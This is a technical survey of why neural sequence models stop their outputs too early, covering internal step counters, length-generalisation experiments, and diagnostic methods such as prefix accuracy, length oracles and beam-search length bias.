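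A test can distinguish the two stopping rules only if the output reaches step 6 with input still left. Any chain of five tables meets this condition, and a strict cut-off would fail on it. The soft cut-off with weights of 12 and 2 handles five and six tables correctly and fails only at seven or more, so a test just beyond the training lengths can still miss the problem.

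## How can a network keep count of its own steps?

To cut off its output at step 6, a network needs an internal value that differs between steps 5 and 6. A recurrent decoder has to build up that value itself.

To look for such a count, researchers can train a probe, a small model that predicts the count from the network's internal values. Accurate predictions show that the values contain the count, but not that the network uses it. To test whether the count affects when the output ends, researchers have to change it while the network runs and see whether the output ends at a different step.

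### Counting in recurrent networks

An LSTM can count with a single number in its memory cell. At each step it computes a new cell value

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t,$$

where the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and the proposed content $\tilde{c}_t$ lies between −1 and 1. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that with both gates at 1, a proposal of 1 adds exactly one to the cell and a proposal of −1 subtracts one. With $f_t=1$ and $i_t=0$, the cell keeps its value. All of these settings sit at the ends of the available ranges, so training can reach and hold them fairly easily.

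A GRU has no separate cell. Its state follows

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\,\tilde{h}_t,$$

so the new value is always a weighted average of the old value and a proposal between −1 and 1. The state therefore stays between −1 and 1, and it can't grow by a fixed amount at every step. It can still count over a short range. Suppose that $z_t$ is always 0.5 and the proposal is always very close to 1. Starting from zero, the state goes through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.938, 0.969 and 0.984 in the first six steps. Each step has its own value, but the gaps halve every time, and the gate has to hold an exact value in the middle of its range. Weiss and colleagues conclude that a GRU can learn to count up to some bound that occurs in training, but will not generalise well beyond it.

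They tested this with networks of ten units that had to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Training used up to 100 of each letter. The LSTM judged strings correctly up to 256 of each. The GRU made errors within its training range, accepting strings with one extra b once there were more than 38 a's. On 1,000 test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) reports separate experiments in which the GRU also counted less well than the LSTM.

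The LSTM eventually failed because its gates were not quite fully open. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by only 0.98 for each b. After 50 of each letter, the cell holds 0.5 instead of zero. One more b would take it to −0.48, which is slightly closer to zero, so the network would start to favor strings with an extra b. The trained LSTM made the same kind of mistake at greater lengths.

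Weiss and colleagues plotted the LSTM's cell values and found that some clearly worked as counters, while the GRU's values were much harder to interpret. These plots are read-out evidence, since the researchers did not alter a counter to see whether the network's classification changed. The networks also only classified complete strings and never had to end an output of their own.

For the lookup-table task, a GRU's short range is enough, because no training output went past step 6. The halving example is only an illustration, but it suggests why a GRU might stop early. The value in that example is 0.984 at step 6 and stays between 0.984 and 1 afterwards. If the network has learned to emit EOS when this value is at least 0.984, it will also emit EOS at steps 7, 8 and 9, unless other evidence outweighs the count. A better counter would not prevent early stopping, because an LSTM that counts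 perfectly can still learn to stop at step 6.

Newman and colleagues found that the hidden states of decoders trained with EOS were arranged by length, which is relevant to whether EOS training damages the content.

### Counting down to a target

A network can also use a count to follow the completion rule. A translation is usually about as long as its source, so a decoder could start from the source length, subtract as it writes, and stop near zero. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) found units in translation networks whose values rise while the network processes the source sentence and fall while it writes the translation. This is also read-out evidence, so it shows that the values follow the length but leaves open how far they control the ending.

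Such a countdown takes its limit from the current input, so a longer source gives a later stop. The cut-off rule instead applies one limit, taken from the longest training output, to every input.

Kikuchi, Neubig and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Output Length in Neural Encoder-Decoders*, built a countdown into an LSTM that writes headlines. They set the decoder's starting memory cell to

$$m_0 = b\cdot \ell,$$

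where $\ell$ is the desired length in bytes (about one per letter in English) and $b$ is a vector that the network learns. During training, $\ell$ was the true length of each headline. The decoder received this number only once, at the start, and had to keep track of the rest by itself. In another version, the researchers computed the remaining length outside the network and fed it in at every step, so the decoder had no need to count.

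Both versions produced outputs close to the requested length. Kikuchi and colleagues requested 30 bytes for a news item about bird flu. The best candidates from the search ran from 28 to 32 bytes when the length was set in the memory cell, compared with 32 to 57 for an ordinary network. A request for 75 bytes produced "two people tested positive for bird flu in eastern turkey health conference", whose last two words seem to be mainly filler.

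Changing the stored length therefore changes where the output ends. This is causal evidence that an LSTM can use a countdown when it has one. But Kikuchi and colleagues designed the network to work this way and trained it with the length as an input, so the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary LSTM develops a countdown. They suggest that the cell subtracts a fixed amount for every word, though they did not measure this.

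### Where a Transformer gets its position

A Transformer with absolute positional encodings doesn't have to count its steps, because the encodings give it each token's position. In an encoder-decoder, the position in the output is the step number. In a decoder-only model, the numbering usually includes the prompt, so the model would have to work out where the answer began and subtract that position from the current one.

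*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, by Chang and Bisk (2025), includes a task in which a model reads a row of identical symbols and reports how many it has seen so far, modulo 10. The researchers started the position numbers at a random value so that the model couldn't convert a position directly into an answer. Models with either of two common absolute position encodings solved the task, even on rows longer than those in training. Chang and Bisk propose that these models identify the first token and then compare its position with the current one. Their evidence for this comes from reading out the hidden states, which cluster together for positions with the same last digit.

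Position can also come from the causal mask, the rule that lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Haviv and colleagues (2022), whom Chang and Bisk cite, suggested that the mask might let a Transformer without position encoding count each token's predecessors. For example, the sequence could begin with a special start token, and the model could spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it can attend to. At position $n$ there are $n$ such tokens, so the start token receives a weight of $1/n$. If the start token has a value of 1 and every other token has a value of 0, the attention output is $1/n$, which identifies the position.

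The signal becomes fainter as the sequence grows. It drops by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, but by only 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. The method also needs at least one token that differs from the rest, because the average of identical tokens is the same at every position. This explains why the models without encodings got only about 12% right on the modulo-10 task, even at trained lengths, and needed an explicit start token to learn it.

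These results concern tasks that require only counting. They show which networks can obtain a step number, but not whether a text-generating network uses one to determine when to stop.

### What happens to a count beyond the training range

The soft cut-off described earlier adds the same amount of evidence for EOS at every step, which assumes that the counter keeps rising past the length of the longest training output. Chang and Bisk tested whether Transformers can keep counting that far. They trained models of one, two and four layers to write the running count under each symbol in a sequence.

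The researchers removed two simpler problems that could make a model fail at greater lengths. A model may have no trained vector for a high position, so they started the position numbers at random values to make training cover all of them. A model may also never have learned to write the higher numbers, so they added the list of numbers in order to the training data, but this didn't help. Models with absolute encodings recited the list and counted perfectly within the training range, yet scored 0% beyond it.

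Another version started the count itself at a random number. A row might begin at 37, for instance, so that the first symbol is number 38. Training then included all the number words up to 100, but never more than 50 symbols in a row. With four layers, every model scored 100% on rows of trained length. At positions beyond 50, the results depended on the encoding:

| Positional encoding | Accuracy beyond the trained count |
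|---|---|
| None | 46.1% |
| Fixed sine waves | 48.6% |
| Learned vector for each position | 51.9% |
| Position as a single number | 83.8% |
| Rotary (rotates queries and keys by position) | 98.9% |

These are the best results from five training runs, each taken at its highest-scoring point in training, so a typical run would do worse. The rotary encoding's success disappeared when the test rows were four times as long as the training rows. A one-layer LSTM generalised perfectly on all the counting tasks, and a plain recurrent network nearly did. Newer recurrent designs, which give up some flexibility so that they can train in parallel, did much worse than either.

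If a network's step count becomes inaccurate beyond the training range, a step-based rule would delay EOS when the count is too low and bring it forward when the count is too high. To follow the cut-off rule, the network only has to distinguish the last trained step from earlier ones. The counting results matter more for what happens after that step. An LSTM cell can steadily add evidence for stopping, while in a Transformer the evidence may become erratic.

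### Line breaks in a Claude model

Large language models also learn to count without a built-in counter or training on a counting task. The best-understood case is text with a fixed line width, as in old emails and source code. To continue such text, a model has to predict at each step whether a word or a newline token comes next. Predicting EOS is similar, except that EOS ends the whole output instead of one line.

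*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides when to break a line. The researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. It had to infer the width from the earlier lines and count characters, although its input tokens are not labelled with their lengths.

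#### How the model counts

The count comes from attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism with their own weights. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends to the previous newline. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens, so the amount still on the newline indicates how long the line is. The head converts this to characters at about four per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads switch over at different distances, and the sum of their outputs is more precise than any one of them. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

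The model stores the count as a position on a twisting curve rather than as a single number that grows. The average internal state for each count from 1 to 150 lies on this curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation along it. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the curve has this shape because neighbouring counts must be kept apart. On a straight line, 150 counts would require either very large values or very small gaps.

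The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with a limit. The model stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the newline tokens. Certain attention heads rotate one curve against the other, so that each count best matches a slightly larger width. Attention to the newline then peaks when the line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but several heads with different offsets together give a clear estimate. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write, and predicts a newline if the word doesn't fit.

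#### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this count. When they deleted the six dimensions from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, and hardly changed elsewhere. They also tested a line that had reached 42 characters out of about 50. The next word was "aluminum" with a full stop, which the researchers treat as needing ten characters. That was too long for the line, so the model predicted a newline. When they replaced the internal state for 42 characters with the average state for other counts, the newline prediction changed. It also changed when they replaced only the six-dimensional part, and when they made a similar replacement in the estimate of remaining characters.

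This is causal evidence that a large model uses a count to decide when to end a line. The researchers also disrupted the count by inserting the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes, without changing the length of the line. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline then attended to the "@@" as well, and the newline prediction broke down. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs used in code or as separators.

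The model compares the count with a width it takes from the text, so the same heads work for different widths. This does not generally make it stop too early. A cut-off based on step count would need the same kind of counter, but with a fixed limit.

### Counts in open models

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar character count in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A linear probe predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.86 at the fifth layer, and the average states again form a helix. Removing the three dimensions that contain the helix sharply increased line-break errors at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect. The model therefore depends on these dimensions, but deleting them could also remove other information they hold, so this test is less specific than the replacement experiment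 on Claude.

Llama was less accurate. Its line breaks missed the target by 13.5 characters on average, and 33.9% of its first predicted breaks came too early. The errors were larger for wider lines. Todd and colleagues suggest that the internal count may be most distorted for values rare in the training data. This would fit the idea that counts become unreliable near the limits of what a model has learned, but the errors also depended on how many earlier lines the model could use to infer the width.

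The researchers then trained the model to bring its internal count closer to an ideal helix, without giving it the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the correct breaks. When they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from other changes that the training had caused. A network can therefore depend on a count and still stop in the wrong place for reasons other than an inaccurate count.

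Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, studied something closer to a step counter. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence of a fixed length that ended in a specified word. They identified a group of components that compares the current position with the goal length and estimates how much remains. These components have the same geometric pattern as one found earlier in another model on a different task. Using probes, they found the same components at work in other tasks, including some where the model has to infer the goal length from context. The abstract does not mention a test in which changing the count moves the EOS token.

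### Reading and shifting the length of an answer

Other researchers have tried to predict the length of a whole answer from a model's hidden states, mainly to save computing time. When a server processes several requests together, it pads the shorter answers to the length of the longest, so grouping answers of similar length reduces the padding. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that can decide when to emit EOS must carry information about the eventual length.

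Their first predictor uses the hidden states of the prompt and gives more weight to tokens where the model's next-token prediction is more uncertain. On their own benchmark of long texts, reasoning problems and repeated samples, its average error was 110.75 tokens, against 146.42 for the best earlier method. It makes its estimate before the model generates any output, so it can't be using a count of output steps. The estimate may instead depend on the type of request, since a proof usually takes a longer answer than a date.

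A second predictor updates its estimate of the remaining length after every token. The estimate could rely on a step counter, but it could also rely on the content, since a model that has just written a conclusion is probably close to the end. Both predictors show only that length can be read out from the network, not that the network uses it to stop, because they would also work on a model that follows the completion rule perfectly.

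Experiments on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, go further by changing the length of the reasoning. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes how to build a steering vector, a direction in the hidden states, from a long and a short chain of reasoning for a single problem. Adding this vector to the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made its reasoning on school mathematics problems longer or shorter, depending on the sign and size of the vector's multiplier, without much loss of accuracy. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar method by Lin and colleagues (2025), who derived their vector from the differences between fast and slow reasoning and used it to speed up or slow down the model's thinking.

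These interventions change when the reasoning ends, but the vectors come from contrasting styles of reasoning, and terse reasoning ends sooner because it has fewer words per step and fewer checks. To show that a step counter was responsible, an experimenter would have to change only the model's estimate of how many tokens it has written, and find that the position of EOS changes while the tokens before it stay the same.

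## How are length errors separated from content errors?

Before looking for a step count inside a network, researchers need to know that its outputs fail by ending in the wrong place. They can check this using only the outputs and token probabilities. The tests range from a simple breakdown of scores by length to measurements of the probability assigned to the end-of-sequence token.

### Exact match at each length

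The simplest method is to group the test examples by the output length they require and compute exact match for each group. If the score is high at the trained lengths and drops sharply just beyond them, the failure is probably related to length.

Variš and Bojar (2021), in *Sequence Length is a Domain*, ran this test on small Transformers that edited strings of zeros and ones. They trained a separate network for each of six operations, using 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 characters, and tested it on unseen strings of three length ranges:

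| Operation | 0–10 characters | 11–15 (trained) | 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 62.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a character at the end | 59.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Add a character at the start | 41.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the first character | 52.5% | 100% | 0% |
| Remove the last character | 0.1% | 100% | 0% |
| Reverse | 0% | 84.4% | 0% |

Every network failed on all of the longer strings. The networks also failed on many of the shorter ones, so the difficulty of long strings can't fully explain the failures.

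Averages over a range of lengths can hide the length at which failures begin. If the researchers drew their strings uniformly from all distinct strings of up to ten characters, about half had exactly ten. A network that copied only those correctly would score about 50%, so the 62.6% score for copying may come mostly from strings just below the trained range.

A more serious weakness is that a score of 0% doesn't show whether the copying network stopped too soon or wrote the wrong characters.

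### Output length against reference length

The next test divides the length of each output by the length of the reference, the correct answer supplied with the test example. The output is too short if this ratio is below 1 and too long if it is above 1.

Variš and Bojar used this ratio in a second experiment, on translation from English to Czech. They grouped sentence pairs by the number of tokens in the Czech translation and trained a separate Transformer on each group, from 1–10 tokens up to 71–80. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference. In each test group, the model trained on sentences of that length and a model trained on the whole corpus were the two best.

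The ratios explain most of the drop in the other models' scores. Models trained on short sentences wrote translations that were too short, while the model trained on 71–80 tokens wrote translations up to ten times too long when the reference had only 1–10 tokens. A model that uses the step number to decide when to stop would behave this way. No training output in the longest group ended before step 72, so such a model would learn that stopping earlier was unlikely. *The Devil is in the EOS* cites similarly overlong outputs from vision-language models fine-tuned on long captions.

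In one published example, the source sentence says that a company does not collect its mail and closed its headquarters in Žižkov more than six years ago. The model trained on up to ten tokens translated the sentence as far as the closed headquarters, leaving out the place and the date. Apart from a grammatical slip, its output looks like a correct translation cut short. The model trained on 51–60 tokens translated the whole sentence and then translated it again in slightly different words.

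In another example, a police spokeswoman says that the perpetrators ended up in custody. The short-sentence model wrote roughly "Talked to her, Marie", followed by a garbled surname. This output is also too short, but its content is wrong from the first word. The length ratio doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Its average can also mislead, since one output at half the correct length and another at one and a half times that length average to 1. In translation, a good version may also be somewhat longer or shorter than the reference.

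The models also had different amounts of training data, from 30.9 million sentence pairs in the group with the shortest sentences to 0.4 million in the group with the longest. Variš and Bojar say that this may have lowered the scores of the models trained on the two groups with the longest sentences. A shortage of data less easily explains translations that are ten times too long.

They also checked whether input length might matter more than output length. When they sorted the training sentences by English length instead, the pattern was less clear in several cases, which they take as evidence that the limit applies to the output. This evidence is indirect, because English and Czech lengths are correlated and the groups differed only partly.

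In a further experiment, a model trained on the whole corpus was fine-tuned on sentences from one length group, this time grouped by English length. Translation quality fell most on sentences longer than those used for fine-tuning, even though the model had seen long sentences earlier in training.

### Prefix accuracy

To separate a correct output that was cut short from a wrong one, researchers check the tokens before EOS. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, turned this check into a set of four error indicators. Each compares an output with its reference and takes the value 1 if the error is present and 0 if it is not:

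- "Any" is 1 if the two strings differ at all.
- "Short" is 1 if the output has fewer tokens than the reference.
- "Long" is 1 if the output has more tokens than the reference.
- "Prefix" is 1 if the two strings disagree at some position that both of them reach.

If the reference is "abba" and the output is "abb", the indicators "any" and "short" are 1 and the other two are 0. For the output "aab", "prefix" is also 1. Averaging each indicator over a test set gives the rate of that kind of error.

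The researchers applied them to Transformers with one layer and one attention head. The networks learned to copy strings of a's and b's, to flip them (write b for a and a for b), or to reverse them. The training strings had 21–30 letters in some runs and 31–40 in others.

On strings longer than the training limit, the overall error rate rose almost immediately to nearly 100% for all three tasks. In copying and flipping, the networks failed mainly by stopping too soon, and the tokens they wrote before stopping were mostly correct. In reversal, the networks wrote the wrong tokens. Exact match would not have distinguished the length errors in copying and flipping from the content errors in reversal.

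Networks trained only to copy or only to flip usually handled strings shorter than the training range correctly, emitting EOS at steps where no training output had ended, so they must have learned something about completion. This ability mostly appeared after their performance within the training range had levelled off, which fits the idea that longer training makes networks rely less on the step number and more on completion. But even after 400 passes over the data, the networks did not recover on strings longer than the training range. Networks trained on all three tasks together did worse on short strings, writing the correct letters but then continuing, usually by repeating the last letter a few times.

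The result for reversal needs some caution because a reversed string starts with the last letter of the input, so a small mistake about where the input ends can spoil the whole comparison. The reverse of "aabab" is "babaa". A network that misses the final b and reverses the rest writes "abaa", which differs from the reference at the first letter although its four letters are in the right order. Zavoral and colleagues acknowledge that checking prefixes may not be enough for this task. They also note that, according to earlier theoretical work, reversal needs at least two layers, and their networks had one.

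Prefix accuracy has two more general weaknesses. First, as in the lookup-table experiment, shorter outputs are more likely to be scored as correct. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, an output of 5 tokens is entirely correct 59% of the time and an output of 20 tokens only 12% of the time. A model can therefore raise its prefix accuracy by stopping earlier. Comparing models over the same number of tokens avoids this. Second, a correct prefix doesn't show that the model could have continued correctly, because it may have stopped just before its first mistake.

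#### A result that ends before the output does

Zavoral and colleagues also trained networks on a padded version of each task. The correct output was the result, followed by one c and enough d's to reach 70 tokens. A string of 35 letters, for example, needed one c and 34 d's. EOS always came at step 71, long after the result had ended.

On strings longer than the training limit, the networks still ended the result too early, but now by writing c instead of EOS. A network can learn this kind of cut-off for any symbol that marks the end of a segment, not only EOS.

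The padded version also rules out the simple explanation that networks fail at positions they have never been trained on. Its training outputs filled every position up to 70 but never contained an a or a b after position 40, even in the runs with the longer strings.

With short input strings, networks trained to copy or flip often ended the padding too soon, a second error that step counting alone would not explain. Stopping at step 71 was correct for every training example, so a network that only counted its steps would have placed EOS correctly. In training, results of 31–40 letters left room for 30–39 padding tokens. A result of 10 letters needs 60, but a network that stays within the padding lengths it has seen can reach at most 49 tokens in total. Many outputs matched the padding lengths seen in training rather than the total length. Some had only 5–15 padding tokens, fewer than any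 training example.

A network can evidently learn a length for each part of an output as well as for the whole output, and these lengths can conflict on new inputs. A researcher who plots only the total step count might miss a rule that depends on the number of tokens since the last c.

### Rerunning the model with EOS blocked

To find out whether a model could have continued, researchers rerun it and prevent it from stopping. Newman and colleagues call their version a length oracle. They set the probability of EOS to zero, let the model write past the end of the longest reference, and then cut its output. On tasks with one right answer, they cut it at the correct length. For translation, they cut it at the length with the highest BLEU score, trying only lengths within seven tokens of the reference to save time.

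With greedy decoding, the second run is identical to the first up to the step where the first run emitted EOS, so only the later tokens give new evidence about the content. If they complete the answer correctly, the model's only error in the first run was stopping too early.

The oracle score estimates how well the model would do with a perfect stopping rule, not how well it would do on its own, because the oracle supplies information that the model lacks. Choosing the best-scoring length inflates the score further. The oracle raised the scores of Newman and colleagues' ordinary models by 0.5 to 1.2 BLEU points on translations of familiar length and by about 3 to 5 points on longer ones. Choosing the best-scoring length probably explains some of the larger gain, but not most of it.

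A failure under the oracle is harder to interpret than a success. On SCAN, models trained with EOS often repeated their last token or wrote unrelated ones past the training lengths. They may never have learned to produce longer content, or learning to predict EOS may have damaged their ability to do so.

A model can also succeed by luck. If its copy of a binary string ends one token early, a random guess completes it half the time. With five tokens missing, the chance falls to about 3%. The test is therefore more convincing when the model has to add several tokens or choose from a larger vocabulary.

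Blocking EOS takes more care with current language models, because many of them can end an answer with any of several special tokens. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* that a base version of the Qwen3 model put most of its stopping probability on one such token, while a version with further training favoured another. If a researcher blocks only one of these tokens, the model may still stop with another, so the researcher has to block all of them. The stop probability is the sum of their probabilities, which Yang and colleagues call the total stopping mass.

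Blocking EOS without a known length can do harm. *Revise, Don't Freeze (2026)* gives an example from a diffusion language model, which fills in the positions of an answer over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. When the researchers blocked EOS in every round except the last, early endings almost disappeared, but 22.9% of the outputs never ended. The model scored 14.0% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 46.0% under a milder method that let it predict EOS but delayed accepting it. A length oracle avoids endless outputs by cutting them off at a known length, but it needs a reference to get that length.

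Zavoral and colleagues proposed blocking EOS, or the letters c and d in the padded tasks, to test whether their networks could continue copying and flipping, but they did not run this test. They relied on prefix accuracy, as did Dubois and colleagues for their lookup-table models. Both experiments show that the outputs were correct up to the point where they stopped, but not that the models could have finished them.

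### Stop probability by step and by progress

A model that finishes correctly with EOS blocked has made a stopping error, but it may have either counted its steps or mistaken something in the content for the end. To separate these explanations, a researcher can give the model correct prefixes from examples of many lengths, record the stop probability after each prefix, and plot that probability against the step number and against the amount of the task that remains.

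The invented soft cut-off from the lookup-table calculation, with its weights of 12 and 2, shows what to look for. These are its stop probabilities for three chains that all have two tokens left to write:

| Tables in the chain | Step | Tokens left | Stop probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 27% |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 95% |

The same number of tokens remains in each case, and only the step number differs. At step 7, by contrast, the stop probability is 27% for both the seven-table and the nine-table chain, although the seven-table chain has two tokens left and the nine-table chain has four. The curves for unfinished chains would coincide if plotted against the step number, but not if plotted against the number of tokens left. Under the completion rule, the stop probability would be near zero in all of these cases and would rise only once the chain was complete.

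The test examples have to vary in length. If they all need 20 tokens, step 15 always means that five tokens remain, and the two plots contain the same information. Many tasks also have no clear measure of progress. A copying task has a known number of letters left, but an unfinished story has no such count.

Giving the model correct prefixes lets the researcher measure every step of every example, but some of these are prefixes the model would rarely have written itself. Using the model's own outputs avoids this problem, but the later steps then include only outputs that had not yet ended, which may be unusual.

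Greedy decoding can end a sequence early even when the stop probability is low. Suppose ten synonyms fit equally well as the next word, each with a probability of 8%, and EOS has the remaining 20%. Greedy decoding picks EOS, although the model gives an 80% probability to continuing. It therefore helps to record the probability of the most likely content token alongside that of EOS. On tasks where only one token is correct, several competing candidates are a sign that the content has become uncertain.

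Even if stopping clearly correlates with the step number, researchers would still have to change the count inside the network to show that it causes the stop.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model trained on outputs of up to 20 tokens has to produce 200 outputs of 25 to 40 tokens, using greedy decoding. The researcher sorts the results and then runs the model again with EOS blocked up to the correct length:

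| First run | Outputs | Second run, with EOS blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Every token and the length correct | 20 | 20 correct |
| Ends early, all tokens correct so far | 120 | 90 correct, 30 wrong |
| Wrong token before the correct end | 60 | 60 wrong |

Exact match in the first run is 20 out of 200, or 10%. Prefix accuracy is 140 out of 200, or 70%, because it counts the outputs that ended early as correct. These scores suggest that the model has mostly learned the content and that its stopping decision causes two thirds of the 180 failures.

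The second run changes this estimate. The 20 exact outputs stay correct because the model never predicted the end-of-sequence token before their correct end. The 60 outputs with wrong tokens stay wrong because greedy decoding repeats the same mistakes. Of the 120 outputs that ended early, 90 become correct. The other 30 become wrong because the first run ended before the model reached a mistake.

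Stopping alone accounts for 90 of the 180 failures. Another 60 are content errors, and in the remaining 30 the model stopped too early but could not have finished correctly anyway. A perfect stopping rule would therefore raise exact match from 10% to 55%, not to the 70% suggested by prefix accuracy.

This does not yet show that the model counts its steps. The researcher would next look at where the 90 recoverable outputs ended. If nearly all ended at steps 21 to 23, whether they needed 25 tokens or 40, the likely cause would be a learned cut-off just beyond the training range. If they ended at widely different steps but always after a certain phrase, the model would more likely be reacting to that phrase.

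### Other causes of short outputs

#### Limits and filters outside the model

Most systems cap the number of tokens a model may write. An output that reaches the cap breaks off without EOS, so the first check is whether the model emitted EOS at all. Yang and colleagues report the share of outputs that reach the cap, which they call the clipping ratio. They trained small models in mathematical reasoning using the judgements of larger ones, with a cap of 7,168 tokens. Many outputs hit the cap because the model had reached the correct answer early and then kept repeating itself, so an output can look cut off even though the model should have stopped long before.

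A separate filter can also interrupt an output. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs (2025)* describes a method for making language models write an exact number of words or characters, and attributes 9% of the method's failures to early stops triggered by safety filters. These stops provide no evidence about the model's own stopping rule.

#### Training examples cut off before their end

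Developers often trim long training examples to a maximum length. If they add EOS after trimming, the model trains on examples that end partway through their content, and it learns to stop there. This can't explain the early endings on the lookup tables and the string tasks, because their training data contained only complete answers. For a model trained on collected text, a researcher would have to check whether the examples at the maximum length are complete. If the developers trimmed the text without adding EOS, the model would not have learned from it to stop at that point.

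#### EOS as padding

In diffusion language models, the user sets the number of positions in advance and the model fills the unused ones with padding. *Rainbow Padding (2025)* reports that such models gave shorter answers when given more positions. The models used EOS both to end an answer and as padding, so they learned to predict EOS at late positions. Placing EOS there made it more likely at the preceding positions, so it spread backwards into the answer.

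*VoidPadding (2026)* explains that this padding effect does not affect left-to-right models, because their causal mask keeps earlier positions from attending to later ones. When a diffusion model stops early, the cause may therefore be padding rather than a step-counting rule.

#### Decoding that favours short sequences

The best-studied cause of short outputs is searching for the most probable sequence. The probability of an output is a product of factors below one, so every additional token lowers it. Suppose a model gives EOS a probability of 0.0001 at the first step. A good translation of twelve tokens, including EOS, with a probability of 0.4 for each token has a probability of about 0.00002, so the empty translation is about six times as probable.

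Greedy decoding would never choose the empty translation here, because EOS is far from the most probable first token. Beam search might, because it keeps a fixed number of the best partial outputs at each step and extends them in parallel. This number is called the beam size. If it is large enough, the empty translation is kept after the first step and can have the highest score at the end.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, found that Russian–English translations got shorter as the beam got larger. With a beam of 10, the outputs were 0.90 times as long as the references. The ratio fell to 0.81 with a beam of 150 and to 0.31 with a beam of 1,000, where 37.3% of the translations were empty. They trace the problem to label bias. If a model gives too much probability to a partial output, it can't correct this later, because the probabilities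 of all the continuations must still sum to one. After EOS the only continuation is to write nothing, so an output that ends too early keeps all the excess probability the model gave to EOS.

They corrected the search by adding a reward for each word. If $s$ is the log-probability of an output with $m$ tokens, the new score is

$$s' = s + \gamma m,$$

where they tuned $\gamma$ on about a thousand sentences so that the outputs had the right length on average. With a beam of 1,000, this raised the length ratio from 0.31 to 1.02 and the BLEU score from 3.7 to 25.7. The model had been able to produce good translations all along.

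Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search procedure that always finds the most probable translation. They applied it to a Transformer translating 2,169 sentences from English into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Greedy decoding and a beam of 10 produced no empty translations, because they failed to find the best-scoring output. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded translations shorter than a quarter of the source, the results still clustered at 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length.

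They also ran a version of the length oracle, searching for the most probable translation of exactly the reference length. The search finished in time for roughly half of the test set. On that half, these translations scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search, so the most probable translations were good once the length was fixed.

Researchers can distinguish this preference for short outputs from a step-based cut-off because it occurs at lengths that are common in training, grows with the beam size, and only ever makes outputs shorter. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need? (2020)* points out that the studies reporting a length bias in translation all used beam search. Variš and Bojar also used beam search, with a beam of 4 and a correction for length, so this preference may have contributed to their short translations, but it can't have made others ten times too long.

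Greedy decoding is the clearest way to check whether early endings come from searching for the most probable sequence. Newman and colleagues used it on SCAN and their models still stopped too soon, so the search was not the cause there.

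## Does learning to predict the end also damage the content?

Even with EOS blocked, a model may fail because learning to predict EOS has damaged its content. To test for this, Newman and colleagues trained two versions of each model. The standard version learned from examples that end in EOS, and the other learned from the same examples without EOS, so it never learned to stop.

They then compared the model trained to predict EOS with the one trained without it, on outputs longer than any in training. Both used a length oracle, which ends each output at the correct length. Any gain from blocking EOS in the model trained with it measures the effect of its length errors. If the model trained without EOS does better still, learning EOS must have harmed the content.

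### Matching brackets

The first task uses strings of brackets in which every opening bracket has a partner of the same type and the pairs nest properly, so "([])" is valid and "([)]" is not. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) defined a version called Dyck-(k,m), which has k types of bracket and allows at most m to be open at once. Newman and colleagues used two types, with limits of 4, 6 and 8. The string "([([()])])" has five brackets open at its deepest point, so the limits of 6 and 8 allow it but the limit of 4 does not.

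To continue such a string, a network must keep track of which brackets are open and in what order. After "([(", the only valid closing bracket is ")", and after that it is "]". Because of the bound, this takes no more memory at token 5,000 than at token 50, so a network that has learned the task should also work on longer strings.

The researchers trained small LSTMs on randomly generated strings and tested them on strings about ten times as long. At each point where a closing bracket was possible, a model passed if it gave the correct type more than 80% of the total probability it gave to closing brackets. The probability of EOS therefore doesn't affect the score. Most matching brackets are close together, so the researchers computed the pass rate separately for each distance and averaged the results. A model that always strongly favored one type, but chose it at random, would score about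 0.5.

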